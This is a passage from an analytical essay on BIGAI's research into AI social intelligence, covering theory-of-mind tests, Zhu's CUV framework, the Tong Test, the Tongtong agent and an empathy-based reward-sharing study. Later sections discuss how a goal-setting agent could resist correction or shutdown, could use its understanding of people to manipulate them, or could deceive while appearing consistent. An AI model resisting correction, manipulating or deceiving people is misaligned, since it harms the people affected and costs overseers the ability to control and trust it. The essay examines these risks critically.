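| GPT-4 | 75% → 76% | 94% → 96% | 33.7 → 35.0 |

Weaker models gained the most, and GPT-4 hardly improved at finding the friend. But the share of GPT-4's negotiations that ended in an efficient deal, one where neither side could gain without the other losing, rose from 8% to 20%.

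The results for GPT-3.5 support the idea of comparing the two beliefs. GPT-3.5 found the friend 18% of the time with only the speaker's own belief, 12% with only the partner's, and 24% with both. The pattern was less consistent for other models and in the negotiation. Poor estimates could also reduce performance, and some pairings of LLaMA models did worse with belief tracking than without it.

Sixteen students also played against GPT-3.5, and they enjoyed the games more when it tracked beliefs. The success rates in the friend task were 57% and 62.5%, which look like four games out of seven and five out of eight, far too few to show a difference. The method also needs a task with a well-defined answer that the speakers can hold beliefs about, and most conversations don't have one.

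### Do current models hand in blank papers?

Zhu thinks the problem is too deep for better prompting to fix. *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), published by Tencent's technology news service, covers an hour-long speech he gave at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. According to the report, Zhu regards social intelligence as the last barrier to general AI and as an area where all current large models hand in blank papers (交白卷), like an exam candidate who writes nothing. That phrase comes from the reporter's summary, not a direct quotation. Zhu's idea of social intelligence includes guessing intentions, reading subtext, understanding responsibilities and interests, and taking part in complex cooperation.

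*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one test in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief problems as six-year-olds, and another in which it matched adults on false beliefs and beat them on irony. The overview also describes how easily the older GPT-3.5 went wrong. The model could solve a problem about a character who is mistaken about what is in a bag, but when the bag was made transparent, it failed to recognise that the character could see inside.

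Newer models do much better. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a false-belief task in which adults tend to be swayed by knowing where the object really is.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) set models a task closer to inverse inverse planning. The models had to make a character believe something, such as that another character is in a certain room. They could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but could not persuade anyone by talking. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

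Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, also addressed the weakness in how Wang and colleagues assigned orders. They had language models and people play repeated games, then fitted models of different orders of reasoning to the players' sequences of choices. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Second-order reasoning best fitted people's choices, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed people.

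Other results are less favorable. In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues' *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), two copies of a model, each assigned a profession, had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For a chef and a gardener, the words might be "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". If both know both professions, "herb" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows both, the chef should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If each knows only their own, both should choose "time".

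Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected nearly every time in the first two situations, but struggled in the third unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. Most of the 14 models scored only 20–30% when one player knew more than the other. But nearly all of these were small or medium-sized open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated the scenarios, which may have helped it.

*SocialEval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models lagged behind people in scripted social situations, both in reaching their goals and in interpersonal skill. The models tended to act kindly even when this made them fail, so part of the gap may reflect how developers train them to behave rather than what they understand. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the field and reports that most researchers remain sceptical that language models have a theory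 of mind.

This evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as "blank papers". GPT-5 came out before Zhu's speech and had already matched or beaten people in tasks that required acting on what others believe. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that these tests, which have clear rules and short horizons, hardly cover the responsibilities and complex cooperation on Zhu's list. In an interview with 晓静 during the conference, Zhu also complained that the industry mistakes outward performance for inner intelligence. That is a different criticism, because it would mean that the models do give answers, perhaps correct ones, without understanding them.

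### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

Researchers disagree about what a correct answer proves. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (acting well in response). They had language models play simple games with very simple partners and found that a model could be good at either one and poor at the other.

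In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It recognised what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. This is like saying that Murat thinks the chocolate is in the drawer and then predicting that he will look in the toy box. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the problem was a failure to use information the model could already extract.

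Slater and colleagues' results suggest that this gap may be closing in stronger models. They turned each of their tasks into a set of questions about the same beliefs. Of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly in 370 but brought about the right beliefs in only 148. GPT-5 answered all the questions correctly in 338 and brought about the right beliefs in 350.

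In *Mind Your Theory* (2024), Wagner, Alon and colleagues object to story tests for another reason. In ordinary life, a person first has to notice that someone else's beliefs matter and decide how deeply to think about them. A model asked "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" doesn't have to do either, so it only has to solve a logic problem. When Wagner and colleagues asked GPT-4o which order of theory of mind various test questions required, it was almost always right. They would prefer tests in which the model takes part in an interaction and isn't told when to consider other minds.

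Interactive tests can also mislead, because a model's payoff can rise without the model understanding its opponent any better. When Sohail and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less than half the time.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace part of the disagreement to two standards: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Evidence about the computation has to come from inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two small models in which researchers found separate internal representations of what the reader of a story knows and what a character believes. Changing these representations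 changed the models' answers, but the representation of the character's belief also shifted with changes in wording that should not have mattered.

### The same objection applies to people

Sohail and colleagues point out that psychologists usually test people with stories too. If a correct answer about Murat doesn't show that a language model would take his beliefs into account when it acts, it doesn't show this about a child either. Adults who understand false beliefs still let their own knowledge distort their predictions, as in the task where GPT-5 was nearly perfect. It would be unfair to accept a test as proof of theory of mind in people but reject it once a machine passes.

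The reply is right that a story alone proves little about anyone, but we have more reason to trust a person's result. We can watch people deal with each other outside the test, and a child hasn't read countless versions of the story, whereas a language model's training data may include similar ones. Slater and colleagues also found that people's success depended less on a task's setting, such as a hotel or a military base, though the difference was modest. On false-belief tasks, success rates typically varied between settings by about two percentage points for people and four for GPT-5.

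Slater and colleagues gave people the actions but not the corresponding questions, so their experiment can't show whether people have a similar gap between knowing what someone believes and acting on it. A fair comparison would give people and models both the questions and the actions.

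## From understanding intentions to acting on human values

A machine can know what people want and still do something else. BIGAI's researchers nevertheless treat social understanding as a basis for value alignment, here in the broad sense of AI systems acting on human values. They have made the argument in pieces, across several papers and speeches. Put together, it has six steps:

1. A useful agent must infer what people intend (stated).
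2. What people intend depends on what they value (stated, as a general claim about behaviour).
3. The agent therefore needs a model of people's values (stated).
4. It must also choose its own tasks when nobody has told it what to do, and for that it needs values of its own (stated).
5. Those values should fit human values (stated).
6. If an agent has the same kinds of values as people and learns their preferences, it will act on those preferences (inferred).

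The first step, that a robot needs to infer its users' intentions from their instructions and feedback, comes from *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022), Science and Technology Daily's account of the scout experiment. The next four come from Peng and colleagues' article proposing the Tong Test. To support step 4, they imagine a household robot that comes across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor next to a spilled coffee, or a small child who wants to play with sharp scissors. They argue that no set of rules or training examples can cover every such case, so the robot needs values to judge what matters.

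Step 6 is the weak step in the argument. Peng and colleagues write as though learning human preferences were enough to achieve alignment, which follows only if that step is true.

### The CUV framework

Zhu's CUV framework includes an agent's values alongside its abilities. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of his 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes an agent by three components. C is its cognitive architecture, or how its parts fit together, U is its skills, and V is its value functions, like the goal weights in the scout game. Every general AI system is then a point in a space made up of C, U and V.

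Two household robots could have the same architecture (C) and skills (U) and differ only in their values (V). One vacuums while its owner is asleep, and the other waits because it gives more weight to quiet. The framework is convenient for describing agents, but it doesn't specify which values an agent should have or how to give it those values. In the abstract, Zhu promises to discuss how morality and social norms "emerge from the CUV framework as a solution to AGI safety", without giving a mechanism.

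In Zhu's view, a general AI agent can take on an open-ended range of tasks, sets tasks for itself, and has values that drive its behaviour. Peng and colleagues list all three traits, along with an understanding of causes and a real or simulated body. They argue that no number of tasks makes a system general, because if 100 aren't enough, 101 won't be either. In his June speech *科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩* (2026), Zhu similarly described BIGAI's own agent as setting and planning its own tasks in complex, changing scenes. A month later, in the World AI Conference speech published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), he called this inner drive the essence of intelligence and contrasted it with passively fitting data.

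### How the Tong Test grades values

The Tong Test is a proposal for measuring abilities and values in a simulated world. ("Tong" is the Chinese word for "general".) Peng and colleagues define a task as a change from one state of the world to another, such as an empty cup becoming full. Software can then generate endless tasks by varying the objects, the people and the starting conditions.

The test grades five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and values, each on a five-level scale. The values scale starts with survival needs, moves through emotional and social values and ends with the values of the group. Peng and colleagues adapted it from psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs. An agent's grade on each scale is the highest level of task it can complete, so its result is six numbers. Clearing a table, for instance, might require level 2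 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning.

To test an agent's values, the examiners give it no goal and watch what it does. If a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table and the agent moves it without being asked, they count that as evidence that the agent values safety.

But an agent might move the cup because it likes objects in the middle of tables, or because its training rewarded moving cups. Ruling out these explanations would take many varied scenes, and Peng and colleagues do recommend generating new scenes for every test. A harder problem is that an agent's level doesn't show how it trades one value against another. Suppose the cup belongs to someone who has asked that nobody touch her desk. The agent has to weigh safety against her wishes, and we couldn't predict its choice from a grade of 2 or 4. The scout game was much simpler, but it did measure trade-offs.

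The article describes a design and reports no scores for any agent. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls standard tests of this kind useful "tools to play with" but not definitive measuring devices, because general intelligence, unlike temperature, isn't precisely defined.

### Tongtong

BIGAI's main attempt to build such an agent is Tongtong, a simulated little girl. In remarks published as Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu describes how the team enlarged Tongtong's world. Tongtong began with toys on a desk, which it learned to pick up and stack. The team then added a room to move around in, an apartment with simulated parents and grandparents, a younger brother and, later, a kindergarten. Tongtong now inhabits "AI Town", which has over a hundred detailed indoor scenes and an outdoor city.

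BIGAI released version 3.0 of Tongtong on 29 March 2026. In *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, He (2026) reports the institute's claims that Tongtong now expresses consistent values over long conversations, looks for books and videos to learn from, and displays its reasoning so that people can trace its decisions. A BIGAI engineer said that this transparency fundamentally avoids the made-up facts and contradictions of language models. In his June speech, Zhu said that the institute was also using the technology in robots and in trial applications in more than 20 fields, including education and elderly care.

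The institute puts version 3.0 at the mental level of a five- or six-year-old. In the 2025 abstract, Zhu had said that the Tong Test placed Tongtong at three to four. The team that built the agent made both ratings by its own standards. The ratings may not use the same scale, because Zhu's June speech refers to eight dimensions of ability and the published test has five. None of these accounts includes scores, a list of tasks or results from real children, and BIGAI doesn't appear to have published a technical evaluation of version 3.0. It also matters which abilities the team means, since most five- and six-year-olds gave wrong answers about what Ayla thinks Murat believes.

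Outside observers take the institute seriously but do not vouch for such claims. CSET considered the project credible because of Zhu's earlier work, his professional network and his openness to different methods. It also reported that Zhu had compared the project's importance to that of "two bombs, one satellite", China's nuclear weapons and space programme. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) urged the United States and its allies to benchmark China's claimed achievements. They warned that it is hard to tell how well abilities learned in simulation carry over to the real world, and that giving AI a body won't automatically lead to general intelligence. Both warnings apply to Tongtong, which BIGAI has developed mostly in simulation.

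### Knowing what people value and caring about it

A con artist has to know what victims want, whom they trust and what they fear, and better knowledge makes the fraud easier. A machine could use this knowledge in the same way, so steps 1 to 3 could all succeed and produce an excellent manipulator.

In BIGAI's own framework, Peng and colleagues put an agent's understanding of social rules in U and its own values in V. An agent may know through U that someone dreads being alone, but V determines whether it comforts that person or sells them something. Nothing in the framework makes V improve when U does.

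They propose working on V directly. Designers can assign a high value to human safety from the start, then adjust the agent's values using feedback from people. They cite the scout experiment as an example of such adjustment, but the scouts had no aims of their own to compete with the player's priorities, and a more capable agent might.

An advantage of a separate V is that people could read it. If Tongtong's values are written down and its decisions follow traceably from them, someone can check for a bad value before it causes harm. However, Peng and colleagues allow values to be explicit, implicit or a mixture, and suggest that an agent could acquire implicit ones through preference learning. Implicit values would be much harder to inspect. Checking that an agent is consistent in conversation can't replace inspecting its values, because a deceptive agent can be consistent too.

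Peng and colleagues give no reply about manipulation. The subject deserves one because He reports that Tongtong 3.0 can grasp what the other person intends and steer the conversation according to its own personality, a skill needed both to care for people well and to swindle them.

### Would such an agent accept correction?

Step 4 creates a different problem. An agent with its own goals will usually achieve less of what it wants if someone changes those goals or switches it off, so it has a reason to resist, even if its goals are nearly right. The Tong Test's scale of values may make this worse, because its lowest level is survival needs. If these include the agent's own survival, its designers will have given it a direct reason to avoid being shut down.

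As a safeguard, Peng and colleagues call it essential to build systems, independent of the agent, that regulate and constrain the tasks it sets itself and the actions it takes. This is sensible, but it implies that matching values may not be enough. They also don't explain how such a system would work. It would have to recognise harmful plans in the unforeseen situations that, according to step 4, no list of rules can cover. If it needs good values to do that, somebody has to align it too.

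By contrast, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of the models' other values, and Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task.

Zhu accepts that safety and regulation matter, but in his July speech he dismissed warnings of human extinction as largely a marketing strategy of AI start-ups. His main example was Anthropic, which he accused of advertising the danger of its Mythos 5 model to attract investors. A company may well profit from a warning, but the warning could still be true, and the profit motive doesn't answer the argument about correction.

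### When interests conflict

Even an agent that cares about people has to decide what to do when their interests clash. Kong, Huang and colleagues studied a small version of this problem with simulated agents in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024). In a mixed-motive game, players gain by cooperating, but each is also tempted to exploit the others. The team came from BIGAI, Peking University and Tsinghua University, and included Song-Chun Zhu.

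In one of these games, Cleanup, four agents earn a point for every apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing. When every agent learns to maximise its own reward, hardly any of them clean, so very few apples grow.

The researchers' method, LASE, makes each agent give part of its reward to the others. The giver loses what the receiver gains. How much agent *i* gives agent *j* depends on how much *j*'s latest action helped:

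share = (Q_actual − Q_expected) / [(N − 1)(Q_best − Q_worst)]

Q is the long-run reward that *i* predicts for itself. Q_actual is the prediction given what *j* did. Q_expected is the average prediction across everything *j* could have done, weighted by how likely *i* thought each action was. Q_best and Q_worst are the predictions for the actions of *j* that would have helped *i* most and least. N is the number of agents, and dividing by N − 1 ensures that no agent gives away more than it earns. A negative share counts as zero. To judge what *j* was likely to do, *i* guesses *j*'s view of the scene from its own and predicts an action from that guess, which is a simple kind of theory of mind.

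Suppose, with invented numbers, that an apple-picker in a group of four predicts a reward of 10 if *j* cleans and 4 if *j* doesn't, and assigns the two equal probability, so its expected reward is 7. If *j* cleans, the picker gives *j* (10 − 7) / (3 × 6), or about 17% of its reward. If it had put the probability of *j* cleaning at 90%, it would have given about 3%. A helper therefore receives less the more its help was expected, and a perfectly predictable helper would get nothing. Kong and colleagues compare this to how people are especially happy when someone they thought unkind helps them. In practice, an agent programmed always to clean still received more than one programmed always to go for apples, presumably because the predictions were imperfect.

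In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LASE agents each cooperated about 93% of the time, whereas ordinary self-interested learners ended up betraying each other. When four LASE agents played Cleanup, one did all the cleaning and the other three rewarded it with gifts. When a single LASE agent played with three self-interested learners, its gifts led one of them to clean.

Kong and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the group's total reward. These agents earned more in three of the four larger games, but in Cleanup two of the four got nothing. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, that group scored 0.50 and the LASE group scored 0.80. The gifts may explain only a small part of this difference, since a group where one agent earns nothing and the other three earn equal amounts would score 0.75.

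Cooperation declined only slightly when the researchers stopped agents from predicting the others' actions and had them treat every possible action as equally likely. The predictions mainly helped agents cooperate while giving less away. With them, average gifts were 11% to 35% smaller, depending on the game.

Kong and colleagues use "empathy" to mean an agent's estimate of how useful others are to it. Giving on this basis protects the agent against freeloaders, but it is a poor model for looking after people. In a care home, such an agent would give nothing to a patient who could do nothing for it. Kong and colleagues don't suggest this use; they mention online negotiation and self-driving cars. They fixed the rule for giving in advance, so the experiment doesn't show agents learning to be generous.

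### Whose values count?

Peng and colleagues want the independent safeguards to keep an agent in line with "the values of human society" rather than those of particular people or organisations. But societies disagree about a great deal, and some organisation has to decide what the safeguards enforce. The article doesn't say which organisation, or how it should settle disagreements.

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) write in *Wuhan's AI Development* that developers in China put values into such systems partly to advance and safeguard the Communist Party's priorities. They cite an earlier CSET paper and the Tong Test article, but the Tong Test article refers only to "social" and "group" values and never mentions the Party. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes a similar point about policy, arguing that success in general AI would tie the resulting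 models to Party-state governance.

The better evidence is about how the state wants to use the technology. Zhu is chief scientist of the Wuhan institute that built the simulated society, and he has said its uses will include monitoring population flow and giving early warnings for "social governance". In his June speech he described a model based on data about a million people, which the team had tried out on traffic jams and emergency evacuations. A Wuhan project on governing an "intelligent society" also helped fund Kong and colleagues' study of altruism. These links make it likely that officials will have a say in what counts as a good outcome, though they don't prove that BIGAI has written Party doctrine into Tongtong.

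Hannas and colleagues connect the simulator with the "city brains" behind China's heavily monitored "safe cities". Zhu rejects the comparison and calls the simulator a general-purpose agent on the scale of a society. His description covers the technology, but not who chooses the agent's values or what someone who disagrees with those values can do.
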